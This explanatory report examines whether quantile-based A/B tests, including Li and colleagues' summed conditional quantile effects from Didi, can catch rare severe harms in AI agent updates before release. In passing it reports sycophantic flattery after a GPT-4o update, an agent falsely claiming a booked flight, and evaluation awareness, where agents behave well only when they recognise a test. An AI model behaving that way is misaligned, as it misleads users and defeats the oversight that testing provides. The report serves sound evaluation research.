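# Can quantile-based A/B tests catch tail-risk regressions in AI agents before release?

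## Comparing two versions of an agent by average and by tail

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Examples include a program that fixes bugs in a company's code and a customer-service system that issues refunds. Companies often revise their agents by swapping in a newer model, rewording the instructions or adding a tool. Before releasing an update, they have to decide whether the new version is good enough, usually by comparing its average performance with that of the old one.

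An update may make an agent's rare, severe failures more frequent or worse without changing its typical behaviour, so comparing averages can mislead. Such an update is a tail-risk regression, where "regression" has its software engineering meaning of a change that makes something worse. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong. The question is whether a developer could catch such a regression before release by comparing the two versions' quantiles, which mark off the better and worse ends of a distribution.

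Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes agents as calling tools over many turns, changing things in their environment and adapting to what they find, so an early mistake can compound. Statisticians call such a system a policy, meaning a rule that chooses each action based on what has happened so far. Each version of an agent is a policy, and a version includes both the model and the software around it, since a change to either can change the next action. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The same version can behave differently on two runs of the same task, so a single run is weak evidence of how that version behaves.

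To compare versions by the harm they do, a grader gives each step or each run a harm score, with higher scores meaning more harm. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If an agent tidies a database, for example, the grader might give 0 for reading a record, 1 for overwriting a spare copy and 40 for deleting live customer data. The cumulative outcome is the sum of the scores over a run, so a run with one of each would total 41. Many runs of one version give a distribution of scores, and the disagreement is about which feature of that distribution to compare.

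The mean and the quantiles are both features of the distribution of scores. The quantile at level τ is the smallest score that at least a share τ of runs do not exceed. For example, the 99th percentile is the quantile at τ = 0.99, so at most one run in a hundred scores above it.

Software firms have long compared versions by A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old version or the new one and compare what happens. Most of these tests look at averages, but not all. At Snap, the company behind Snapchat, teams typically work on the 50th and 90th percentiles of app performance, according to *CONQ* (2020), because they also care about the users whose app runs worst. The gap between versions at a given level is the quantile treatment effect, or QTE:

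QTE(τ) = quantile at τ under the new version − quantile at τ under the old version

*Evaluating Dynamic Conditional Quantile Treatment Effects with Applications in Ridesharing* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies this definition to policies that act in many steps, using data from the ride-hailing company Didi. The effect is the quantile of a cumulative outcome, such as drivers' total income over a day, under the new policy all day minus the same quantile under the old policy all day. This is hard to estimate because the quantile of a total is not in general the sum of the quantiles of its parts. The worrying tail is the low one for driver income but the high one for harm scores, where a positive QTE at a high quantile level means the new version is worse in the tail.

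### A worked example

Suppose version A of an agent has a low harm score of 1 in every run. Version B, the proposed update, scores 0 in 98% of runs and 50 in the other 2%.

| Harm score | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median (τ = 0.50) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 50 | +49 |

The two versions have the same mean, since 2% of 50 is 1. B looks better at the median and the 95th percentile, but far worse at the 99th. Every row uses the same runs, and the comparison reverses above the 98th percentile.

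A test at the 99th percentile can miss severe harms that occur in fewer than 1% of runs. Suppose B now fails less often but more severely, scoring 200 in 0.5% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its mean is still 1, but its 99th percentile is now 0, so the test would favour B despite the great damage it does in those rare runs. The tester has to decide how rare a harm still counts and set the percentile accordingly before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose a percentile that gives the verdict they want.

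A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. If a few of the original B's bad runs, fewer than one in a hundred of all its runs, scored 5,000 instead of 50, the 99th percentile would stay at 50. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst share of cases, would increase.

Real data can show a similar but smaller gap between average and quantile effects. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) includes an analysis of a well-known American job-training experiment, in which training raised earnings by about $1,790 on average. The effect was zero at the 10th percentile, about $1,040 at the median and about $2,780 at the 90th percentile. The 90th-percentile estimate is also much less precise, with a standard error of about $1,970, compared with $670 for the average. This difference in precision matters for any release decision based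 on the 99th percentile.

### What a quantile effect leaves out

A QTE compares two distributions and does not reveal how any individual case changed. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of an A/B test in which half the users click under each version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, helping half the users and harming the other half. The data look the same in both cases because each user sees only one version.

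In *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), Kallus extends the point to whole distributions. If people's outcomes follow the same bell curve under both versions, the QTE is zero at every level. Nobody gains or loses if each person's outcome is the same under both versions, but if each person's two outcomes are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth of people lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The usual experiment, however large, cannot distinguish these cases using outcomes alone.

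Economists disagree about how much this matters. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* defends the QTE on the grounds that someone who must choose one version for everybody needs only the two outcome distributions. Kallus objects that such reasoning treats the decision as a choice between two lotteries, when a decision-maker who cares about fairness should worry about the individuals.

For a release screen, the defence seems mostly right. The developer usually ships one version to everyone, and a rise in the frequency or severity of the worst runs is a change in the distribution. Still, if an update stops deleting one customer's files and starts deleting another's, every QTE is zero even though the second customer is worse off. Unlike labour economists, agent testers can address this by running both versions many times on the same task and comparing the results task by task.

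### Live tests and tests before release

In an ordinary A/B test, real users get the new version, and the company judges it by what happens to them. This is fine for testing the colour of a button. But a live test of version B above with 10,000 runs would reveal the problem by producing about 200 runs with a harm score of 50.

The alternative is to run both versions in a test environment, on prepared or recorded tasks, without users. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AGENT-RISK* that a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed, while a new test campaign requires more runs and may not match deployment. Anthropic makes a similar comparison. It notes that automated tests affect no users and can cover thousands of tasks, but create false confidence if the tasks don't resemble real use. It adds that live A/B tests measure what users experience, but take days or weeks and work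 only for changes that a company has already deployed to some users.

A small live trial comes before the general release, but its participants are already using the new version and can be harmed by it. A company can reasonably accept that risk if the harm is a slow-loading page, but if it is a deleted database, the company has to compare the versions without users. Most of the experience that firms have with quantiles comes from tests with users.

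### What a release screen has to do

A release screen is a test that a new version must pass before users get it. To catch a tail-risk regression, the screen must measure the right outcome, on cases like those in deployment, with enough runs and known rates of false alarms and misses.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had passed its offline evaluations and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on aggregate signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the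 strength of the evaluations and the A/B test. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the A/B test was partly measuring whether the training had worked. The flattery was noticeable in ordinary use, not only in the tail, and comparing quantiles of the same ratings would have helped little because the ratings were the wrong outcome to measure.

A grader that reads only an agent's closing message will score a failed run as a success if the agent reports success. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation.

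Even a good harm score helps little if the test cases don't represent real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also says that models distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is a problem for any test, especially one that measures the tail. An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would have low harm scores even in the upper tail during testing, but could have higher ones in real use. Even without evaluation awareness, a test can miss the worst runs because they may come from a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

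A test with too few runs can also miss the bad ones. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, which is sensible early in development, when most changes have large effects. But in 50 independent runs of version B, there is a 36% chance that none is bad, which would make B look flawless. Even much larger tests can miss rarer failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a failure that would occur about a hundred times in ten billion prompts after deployment. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no instance of it. Because the failure affects only one prompt in a hundred million, it also wouldn't change the 99th percentile, however large the test.

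Finally, a screen is of little use if its error rate is unknown. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated release decisions for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Simply comparing pass rates let through 29.3% to 41.8% of the versions that had got worse. A statistical gate, which computes the probability that the pass rate has fallen by more than a set margin, still let through 22.2% to 35.1%.

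Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured both kinds of error using logs of 8,537 conversation turns from 1,136 users of a real business-analysis agent. To measure false alarms, they randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so every alarm was false. A test that treated each turn as independent raised at least one alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users can shift a rate by themselves. Grouping the data by user and recalibrating the thresholds reduced this to 4.5%.

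To measure how often the test misses regressions, they planted defects in the logs. The corrected test caught a rise of 3.2 percentage points in the failure rate 80% of the time. The agent was already failing on 3.6% of turns, so failures had to nearly double before the test became that reliable. It would catch a two-point rise, the size of version B's defect, less than 80% of the time. Both studies measure how often a system fails. Measuring how badly it fails in its worst runs is harder with the same data.

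No study appears to have compared AI agents by quantile and met all four requirements, from choosing a harm score to making a release decision and checking what happened afterwards. Statistical theory covers what quantiles of many-step outcomes mean and how many runs a tail comparison needs. Ride-hailing and software firms have compared quantiles in live experiments, on outcomes such as income and app performance. Other researchers have studied rare harmful outputs of language models, tested agent versions in simulated tasks, or made forecasts from replayed conversations and checked them against deployment. Answering the question requires combining these lines of work.

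## Why summed per-step quantile effects differ from the quantile of the total

Although the harm in a run is the sum of the harms at its steps, comparing quantiles at each step and adding up the differences is not a reliable way to find a tail-risk regression. Adding works for averages. If an agent's mean harm score is 0.01 at each of 20 steps, its mean total is 0.2, whether the harms fall in the same runs or in different ones. But a quantile of the total depends on which runs the harms fall in, so the sum of the step quantiles can be far above or far below it.

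Suppose an agent's scores at 25 steps are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 95th percentile at each step is 1.645, and the 25 percentiles sum to 41.1. But a run with a high score at one step usually has ordinary scores at most of the others. High and low scores partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 5 and a 95th percentile of 8.2.

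When harms are rare, the sum can instead be too low. Suppose an agent takes two independent steps, each with a 4% chance of causing a harm of 10. At each step, 96% of runs score 0, so each step's 95th percentile is 0. But 7.8% of runs have a harm in at least one step, so the 95th percentile of the total is 10.

A tester therefore can't assume that the summed quantiles are an upper bound on the total's quantile. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (Imamura and Kato, 2025) points out that for normal scores, the sum is an upper bound at levels above the median and a lower bound below it. For the yes-or-no harms above, the sum is too low at levels between about 92% and 96%. At the 99th percentile it is too high, because the two steps' quantiles are 10 each and sum to 20, while the total's quantile is only 10. These errors must balance because a score's mean is the average of its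 quantiles over all levels, and the mean of the total is the sum of the steps' means.

### An update that changes only how harms cluster

An update to an agent can easily change these errors, so they may not cancel when the tester subtracts one version's result from the other's. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of a harm of 1. In the old version, the steps fail independently. In the new version, 1% of runs fail at all 20 steps and the rest have no failures.

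| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share of runs with any harm | 18.2% | 1% | −17.2 points |
| 90th percentile of the total | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 99.5th percentile of the total | 2 | 20 | +18 |
| Sum of the 20 per-step 99.5th percentiles | 20 | 20 | 0 |

At any single step the two versions are identical, with a 1% chance of a harm of 1. The per-step quantile effects are therefore zero at every level, and so are their sums. Yet the 99.5th percentile of the total is ten times as high under the new version. The new version would do better on a test of the harm rate, because far fewer of its runs contain any harm. Even the 99th percentile of the total falls, from 2 to 0, because the bad runs make up exactly 1% of runs and so lie just above that percentile.

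The summed effect can also have the wrong sign. If the new version's harms are slightly milder (0.9 instead of 1), the summed effect at the 99.5th percentile is −2, which looks like an improvement, but the true effect is +16.

Switching from quantiles to conditional value at risk (CVaR) does not solve this. Summing the per-step CVaRs does give an upper bound on the CVaR of the total. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) notes that the CVaR of a total never exceeds the value it would have if all the parts were high together. But subtracting one version's upper bound from the other's does not bound the difference between their actual CVaRs. In the example, the average harm in the worst 1% of runs rises from about 2.1 to 20, while the sum of the per-step CVaRs is 20 both times.

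### When quantiles do add

In the new version of the example, the per-step quantiles sum to 20, which is also the true 99.5th percentile of the total. They match because the same runs are the worst at every step. The whole error comes from the old version.

Step scores are comonotonic if a run that scores higher than another at any step scores at least as high at every other step. Equivalently, the score at each step depends on one common factor and never falls as that factor rises. For example, suppose U is drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each run, and the run scores 10U at one step and 30U at the next. The 90th percentiles of the two steps are 9 and 27. The total is 40U, and its 90th percentile is 36, exactly the sum of the two. If the second step had its own independent draw, the 90th percentile of the total would be 32.3.

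Imamura and Kato prove that, for outcomes with finite means, the quantile of the total equals the sum of the quantiles at every level only if the outcomes are comonotonic. Their argument uses the averaging fact above. If the total's quantile never exceeded the sum at any level, the two would have to be equal at every level, because both average to the same mean.

A release screen needs the equality only at the level it tests, which requires a weaker condition. *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (Huang, 2025) defines a common tail event as a set of cases in which every component is at least as high as in any case outside the set. If the steps share such events at a series of levels rising to 99%, their 99th percentiles add up to the 99th percentile of the total. This condition is met when the same runs make up the worst 1.1% at every step, the same runs make up the worst 1.01%,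 and so on towards 1%. The steps can rank runs differently within the worst 1% and among the ordinary runs.

The quantiles can also add in an empty way, when harms are so rare that every 99th percentile is 0.

### The result of Li and colleagues

Didi's experiments alternated between the old and new dispatch policies within each day, so nobody could observe a full day's income under either policy. Li and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) could estimate quantile effects hour by hour, but they needed a justification for adding them up.

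They begin by holding circumstances fixed. Let Eₜ stand for the features up to step t that affect outcomes but that the policy cannot influence, such as extreme weather. Let Yₜ be the outcome at step t when one version has acted at every step so far, and let m be the number of steps. Their conditional quantile treatment effect, or CQTE, compares the totals:

CQTE(τ) = quantile at τ of (Y₁ + … + Yₘ) under the new version, given Eₘ − the same quantile under the old version, given Eₘ

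The summed conditional effect, SCQTE, takes quantiles at each step and then adds:

SCQTE(τ) = sum over t of [quantile at τ of Yₜ under the new version, given Eₜ − quantile at τ of Yₜ under the old version, given Eₜ]

Proposition 1 in the paper gives conditions under which CQTE and SCQTE are equal. It requires each run, or each day at Didi, to have a rank U that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of the circumstances. The outcome at every step must be a fixed function of the circumstances, the policies used so far and that same U. Under either version, the outcome must rise strictly with U.

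To see why this is enough, we hold the version and circumstances fixed and write fₜ(u) for the outcome at step t in a run with rank u.

1. Since fₜ rises strictly, the outcome at step t is at most fₜ(τ) exactly when U is at most τ. That has probability τ, so fₜ(τ) is the step's quantile at level τ.
2. The total in a run with rank u is f₁(u) + … + fₘ(u). A sum of rising functions also rises, so a higher rank always means a higher total.
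3. The total is therefore at most f₁(τ) + … + fₘ(τ) exactly when U is at most τ, which again has probability τ. So the sum of the step quantiles is the quantile of the total.
4. The same argument applies to the other version. Subtracting one result from the other gives CQTE(τ) = SCQTE(τ).

The definitions condition on Eₜ at each step but on Eₘ for the total. This causes no problem because U is independent of the circumstances at all times, so learning about later circumstances does not change a run's rank.

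The third point of the argument fails if each step has its own rank. A total could then be high because of a very high rank at one step or moderately high ranks at several, and no single cut-off in U would separate high totals from low ones. Sharing U across steps is therefore a strong assumption, since it implies that if a day's income at nine in the morning is at the 90th percentile for its circumstances, its income in every later hour is too.

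Economists also use rank variables to link the two versions. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) defines rank invariance, which means that a person has the same rank with the treatment as without it. Under this assumption, a tester could read a quantile effect as the effect on particular people. Proposition 1 requires only that ranks stay fixed from step to step. It doesn't require rank invariance, because the proof treats each version separately.

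### Strict monotonicity and scores that are mostly zero

The requirement that outcomes rise strictly with U suits drivers' income, which varies continuously, but not harm scores. A strictly rising function of U never gives two runs the same value, but a typical agent scores exactly 0 at most steps of most runs. *A New Characterization of Comonotonicity and its Application in Behavioral Finance* (2013) states the general rule that a quantile function rises strictly only if the variable takes no single value with positive probability. Read literally, Proposition 1 therefore does not apply to such a score.

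The equality holds even if a step's score doesn't strictly increase with rank, as long as it never falls. Suppose the score is 0 for every rank up to 0.99 and 1 above it. The first point of the proof fails, because a run scores no more than its median value of 0 with probability 0.99 instead of 0.5. But the quantile is still the function's value at τ, and a sum of functions that never fall also never falls. The new version in the 20-step example has step scores of this form, and its quantiles add. Strict monotonicity therefore only makes the proof easier, and the substantive requirement is that, in given circumstances, each version's steps are comonotonic.

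Summing per-step quantile effects can give the right answer even when the quantiles themselves don't add. If an update adds 0.1 to the score at each of 25 independent normal steps, the summed effect and the true effect are both 2.5 at every quantile level, because adding the quantiles produces the same error for both versions and the errors cancel. But if the update leaves the average alone and raises the standard deviation at each step from 1 to 1.2, the summed effect at the 95th percentile is 8.2, five times the true effect of 1.6. A tail-risk regression is more like the second update, since it changes the spread of the scores or the way they cluster.

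### A conditional effect is not the unconditional one

Even where CQTE and SCQTE agree, they describe the effect in given circumstances, whereas the QTE defined in the previous section covers all runs together. Li and colleagues chose the conditional effect because the unconditional one is very hard to estimate over many steps and holding circumstances fixed can reduce the variance of the estimate.

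The overall mean effect is the average of the mean effects for each kind of task, so it would hardly matter which we calculated. But the overall quantile effect can be completely different from the average of the quantile effects for each kind of task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are routine and half are risky, and any harm that occurs scores 100.

| Tasks | Harm rate, old | Harm rate, new | 95th percentile, old | 95th percentile, new |
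|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Risky | 8% | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| All | 4.5% | 6% | 0 | 100 |

The effect at the 95th percentile is zero for both routine and risky tasks, but +100 for all tasks together. To get the overall quantile, one has to average the distributions and then find the quantile, rather than average the quantiles. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) does it this way. A score at the 95th percentile of all runs might be at the 99th percentile for routine tasks and the 91st for risky ones. *Unconditional Quantile Partial Effects via Conditional Quantile Regression* (2023) shows that the overall effect of a small change is therefore a weighted average of conditional effects at different quantile levels.

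The conditional effect can also be more sensitive than the overall effect. Suppose one task in ten involves a live database, and an update raises the harm rate on those tasks from 0 to 8%. The 95th percentile for those tasks rises from 0 to 100. Across all tasks the harm rate is 0.8%, so neither the 95th nor the 99th percentile moves. *Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) recommends conditional quantile effects because they can reveal a higher chance of very poor outcomes for some people when the average effect is neutral or good. A developer deciding on a general release needs the overall distribution, but it makes sense to also look at dangerous kinds of task separately.

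With agents, it is also harder to decide what to hold fixed. At Didi, outside conditions such as the weather keep changing throughout the day. An agent doesn't influence the request or the initial files, but much of what comes later in its run is a response to what it did. For example, a user's angry third message can't be included in Eₜ if a different version of the agent would not have provoked it.

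### Whether one rank could govern an agent's run

For an agent, comonotonicity would mean that runs of the same task under the same version rank in the same order at every step. Whether that is plausible depends on how an error at one step affects later steps.

Many errors persist after they enter a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs the agents kept and reused the faulty information. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. The language model Claude annotated the runs, and where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the fault's origin within one step of it 59% of the time. Nearly all the failures were wrong or missing answers rather than damage to outside systems, so they are only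 indirect evidence about harm.

A fault that persists can produce comonotonic scores. Suppose that at each of 20 steps a fault has a 1% chance of entering a run that is still clean, and that it then causes a harm of 1 at that step and every later one. A run whose fault enters earlier is at least as bad at every step as one whose fault enters later, so the time of entry ranks all the runs. The per-step 95th percentiles are 0 for the first five steps and 1 for the other fifteen, which sums to 15, and the 95th percentile of the total is also 15. But this depends on every fault being equally severe. If severity varies, the order of two runs can change between steps, because a mild fault that enters at step 5 does more harm at step 10 than a severe one that enters at step 15, but less harm at step 18.

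Persistence is also far from complete. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) paused an agent in simulated household tasks, inserted failed actions and their error messages into its history, and let it continue from the same state. One insertion lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, so the failures themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points. This is good evidence that steps are dependent, but the effect is much smaller than it would be under comonotonicity, where an early failure would largely determine what follows.

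An update can change how strongly an agent's steps depend on each other. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more errors when they can see their own past errors, and in its tests they performed better when they could see only their most recent turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. An update that turns off this reasoning or lengthens the agent's memory could therefore concentrate errors in fewer, worse runs.

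Other errors are isolated slips. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models a task as a chain of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure. If real agents failed like this and each slip did separate harm, they would resemble the old version in the 20-step example, where summing the per-step effects is badly wrong. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that the success curves Ord relied on cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

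Task difficulty is a common factor that can make many steps go badly together. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which all runs by one agent on one task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. But task difficulty offers little support for Proposition 1, which holds the task fixed. Difficulty is then the same for every run being compared, so the shared rank has to come from something else that varies between them.

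Recovery breaks comonotonicity more directly. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) observes that comonotonic variables don't hedge each other: a bad result in one is never offset by a good result in another. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it is hedging. Suppose the old version deletes and restores a file in 2% of runs, and the grader scores the deletion 40 and the repair −40. The new version deletes a file in only 1.5% of runs but never restores it. The per-step 99th percentiles are 40 and 0 under both versions, so the summed effect is zero, but the 99th percentile of the total rises from 0 to 40.

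Failed runs are a poor guide to how often agents recover, because they exclude the runs that recovered fully. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), later agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify a false claim passed to them. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an older result in which a coding agent built on GPT-4 eventually succeeded at its edits 90.5% of the time overall. After a failed edit, that rate fell to 57.2%, so the agent still recovered more than half the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues also give a simple model in which an error enters a clean run with a 3% chance per step and turns into irreversible failure with a 5% chance per step. Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 25% per step raises the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

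Finally, some harms end the run. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a harm that scores 50 and ends the run, and the grader scores the steps that never happen as 0. Over 20 steps, 18.2% of runs end this way, so the 95th percentile of the total is 50, while the per-step 95th percentiles sum to 0. At the 99.5th percentile, the per-step values sum to 1,000, though no run can score above 50. If the grader instead repeated the score of 50 at every remaining step, the scores would be comonotonic, as with the persistent fault, but an accident at step 1 would count twenty times as much as the same accident at step 20.

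Steps are also less comparable between agent runs than hours are between days. Every day has a five o'clock under either dispatch policy, but step 12 may be a search in one run and a payment in another, and a third run may end before reaching it. A tester also can't measure steps in short tasks and add them up for long ones. *seqBench* (2025) found that an error at an early step, such as the fifth, was substantially more likely in an 80-step problem than in a 20-step one. In four experiments on two models, Zhao likewise found lower accuracy on the same first steps when the task required twice as many steps.

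Agent testers can usually avoid the problem that Li and colleagues had to solve, because each version can complete the whole task in a test environment. The tester can then total the harm in each run and compare the quantiles of those totals, without assuming anything about how the steps are related. Adding up per-step effects is worth considering only when complete runs of one version are unavailable, for example when the data come from logs that mix versions. If complete runs of the old version exist, the tester can rank them by harm at each step of the same task and check whether the order holds. If the order keeps changing from step to step, more data will make the per-step estimates more precise but won't bring their sum closer to the quantile of the total.

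## How quantile effects of sequential policies are estimated

When each test run uses one version from start to finish, the tester only has to add up the harm scores in each run, sort the totals for each version and subtract the old version's sample quantile from the new version's. With 1,000 runs per version, the sample 99th percentile is the 990th-smallest total. If that is 4 for the old version and 31 for the new one, the estimated QTE is +27.

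The tester can bootstrap the estimate to see how far chance could move it. This means drawing 1,000 totals at random, with replacement, from each version's results, recomputing the difference, and repeating this many times. If several runs share a task, the tester should draw whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. The bootstrap is least reliable in the far tail because it never produces a total worse than the worst one in the data.

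The mix of test tasks may also differ from the real mix. If half the test tasks are risky but only a tenth of real ones are, each risky run should count as 0.2 of a run and each routine run as 1.8. The 99th percentile is then the smallest total for which the runs at or below it carry at least 99% of the weight. This is a simple case of importance weighting, with one ratio per run.

### Why Didi could not subtract daily totals

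Li and colleagues analysed an experiment that ran from 10 to 23 December 2021. Didi switched between its old and new dispatch policies every hour, with the first policy chosen at random each day. Because each day mixed both policies, neither had its own daily totals that could be sorted to find quantiles.

If Didi had given each policy whole days instead, 14 days would have produced about seven daily totals per policy, and the sample 90th percentile of seven totals is the largest one. Most new policies on ride-hailing platforms improve the main metrics by only 0.5% to 2%, and ordinary differences between days can easily hide an effect that small. When the policies alternate by the hour, a busy day raises the figures for both.

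The drawback is that every hour under the new policy, apart from the first of the day, follows an hour under the old one. Dispatch decisions have delayed effects, since the choice of driver for one passenger can leave a later passenger with no driver within reach. If analysts compared the nine o'clock hour under each policy, they would credit or blame the new policy for where the old one had left the drivers. They want to know how a full day under each policy would go, but the data come from a mixture of the two, so this is an off-policy evaluation problem.

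### The two models and the closed formula

Li and colleagues deal with the delayed effects by modelling them. Let Aₜ be 1 if the new policy acts at step t and 0 if the old one does, and let Sₜ be the state, a numerical description of the situation at that step. At Didi, the state was the number of ride requests and the total time that drivers spent online. The outcome Yₜ was drivers' total income in that hour. The outcome model is:

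Yₜ = β₀(t, U) + β(t, U)·Sₜ + γ(t, U)·Aₜ

U is the day's rank, which stays the same at every hour. The coefficients can vary with both the hour and the rank, so the new policy may add more income on a good day than on a bad one. The state model is:

Sₜ₊₁ = φ₀(t) + Φ(t)·Sₜ + Γ(t)·Aₜ + Vₜ₊₁

Here Γ(t) is the policy's effect on the next state, Φ(t) is how much of the present state persists, and Vₜ₊₁ is a random shock with mean zero. The coefficients in this model don't depend on U.

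If the shocks are independent of U and the policy doesn't affect them, the starting state and the shocks can serve as the circumstances that the conditional effect holds fixed. The outcome at each step must also never fall as U rises, in the same circumstances. (The preprint required a strict rise, but the journal version of Proposition 1 drops this.) The conditional effect on the total, CQTE, then equals the summed effect, and Proposition 2 gives a formula for it:

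CQTE(τ) = sum over t of γ(t, τ) + sum over t of β(t, τ)·Dₜ

Dₜ is the gap in the state at step t between a day entirely under the new policy and one entirely under the old. It starts at D₁ = 0 and follows Dₜ₊₁ = Φ(t)·Dₜ + Γ(t), so part of the existing gap persists and the latest action adds to it. The baseline terms, starting state, and shocks cancel because they are the same under both policies.

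For an agent, the state might be the number of corrupted records in a database. Suppose a run has three steps, and at each step the new version corrupts two more records than the old one. During each step, the agent also repairs half of the records corrupted in earlier steps. The gap in corrupted records at the start of each step is then 0, 2 and 3. At the quantile being tested, each corrupted record adds 3 to a step's harm score, and the new version's action adds 1 directly. The direct effect is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the effect through the records is 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15, so the CQTE is their sum, 18.

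Li and colleagues report these two parts separately. The direct effect compares using the new policy at every step with using it at all earlier steps and the old policy only at the current one. The carry-over effect is the remainder, which comes from the state that earlier actions left. The distinction could help a developer find the cause of a regression, since a dangerous action and poor clean-up after earlier actions need different fixes.

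The formula has a serious weakness for detecting tail-risk regressions. The outcome model describes quantiles, but the state model describes only averages. Suppose the old version corrupts one record in every run, while the new version corrupts 100 records in 1% of runs and none in the others. The average is the same, so Γ is zero and the estimated carry-over effect is zero at every quantile level, even though all the damage now falls on 1% of runs. The method excludes such cases by assuming that the policy doesn't affect the shocks. That assumption may be reasonable for the number of ride requests in a city, but an update to an agent could easily violate it.

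### Fitting the models and testing the effect

The coefficients of the outcome model come from quantile regression, which fits a line with about a fraction τ of the outcomes below it. Ordinary least squares penalises squared errors, but quantile regression penalises each error in proportion to its size, with weight τ for outcomes above the line and 1 − τ for outcomes below it. At τ = 0.9, the penalty for an outcome one unit above the line is nine times the penalty for an outcome one unit below, which pushes the line up until about a tenth of the outcomes lie above it. The state model only has to estimate averages, so least squares is enough.

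Li and colleagues fit both models separately for each hour, using one observation per day. For the December experiment, they estimate each hour's four outcome-model coefficients (a baseline, two state variables and the policy) from 14 observations. Because these estimates are noisy, the researchers smooth each coefficient over the day by replacing it with a weighted average of its estimates for all hours, giving nearby hours the most weight. They choose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation, checking how well each setting predicts data left out of the fit.

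Smoothing makes sense if the policy's effect at nine o'clock is close to its effect at ten. It is harder to justify for an agent, whose consecutive steps may have little in common.

The smoothed coefficients go into the formula to give an estimate of the CQTE. Its sampling distribution is complicated, so Li and colleagues approximate it with a bootstrap:

1. They subtract the fitted values from the observed ones, which leaves a residual for every hour of every day.
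2. They draw whole days of residuals at random, with replacement, and add them to the fitted values to create an artificial experiment. Drawing whole days preserves the dependence between hours.
3. They estimate the CQTE again from the artificial data, and repeat the process many times.
4. They subtract the original estimate from each new one. If the original estimate is larger than 95% of these differences, they conclude at the 5% significance level that the true effect is positive.

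At Didi, a positive effect was desirable because it meant higher income, but with harm scores it would be a sign of a regression. Finding no such effect would not show that the new version is safe, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

Li and colleagues simulated experiments using models fitted to data from a period when Didi ran a single policy. When there was no effect, the test for the total effect gave a false positive in 3.6% to 6.1% of simulations, close to the intended 5%. The method detected direct effects much more often than carry-over effects. In one setting, they simulated 20 days of hourly switching, with a new policy that raised both income and the state variables by 5% of their typical levels. At the median, the method detected the direct effect in 93.6% of simulations and the carry-over effect in 7.8%. Doubling the number of days raised the detection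 rate for the carry-over effect to only 23.3%. The simulated data came from the same models that the method assumes, so the results don't show how it performs when those models are wrong.

The estimate still has to include the carry-over effect, though. In other simulations, the new policy affected income only through the state. A method that treated each hour as independent failed to detect the effect, while both the CQTE test and a test of the average detected it. The CQTE test did better than the test of the average at the median and the 80th percentile, but worse at the 20th. In a further simulation where the average effect was zero, only the CQTE test detected the change.

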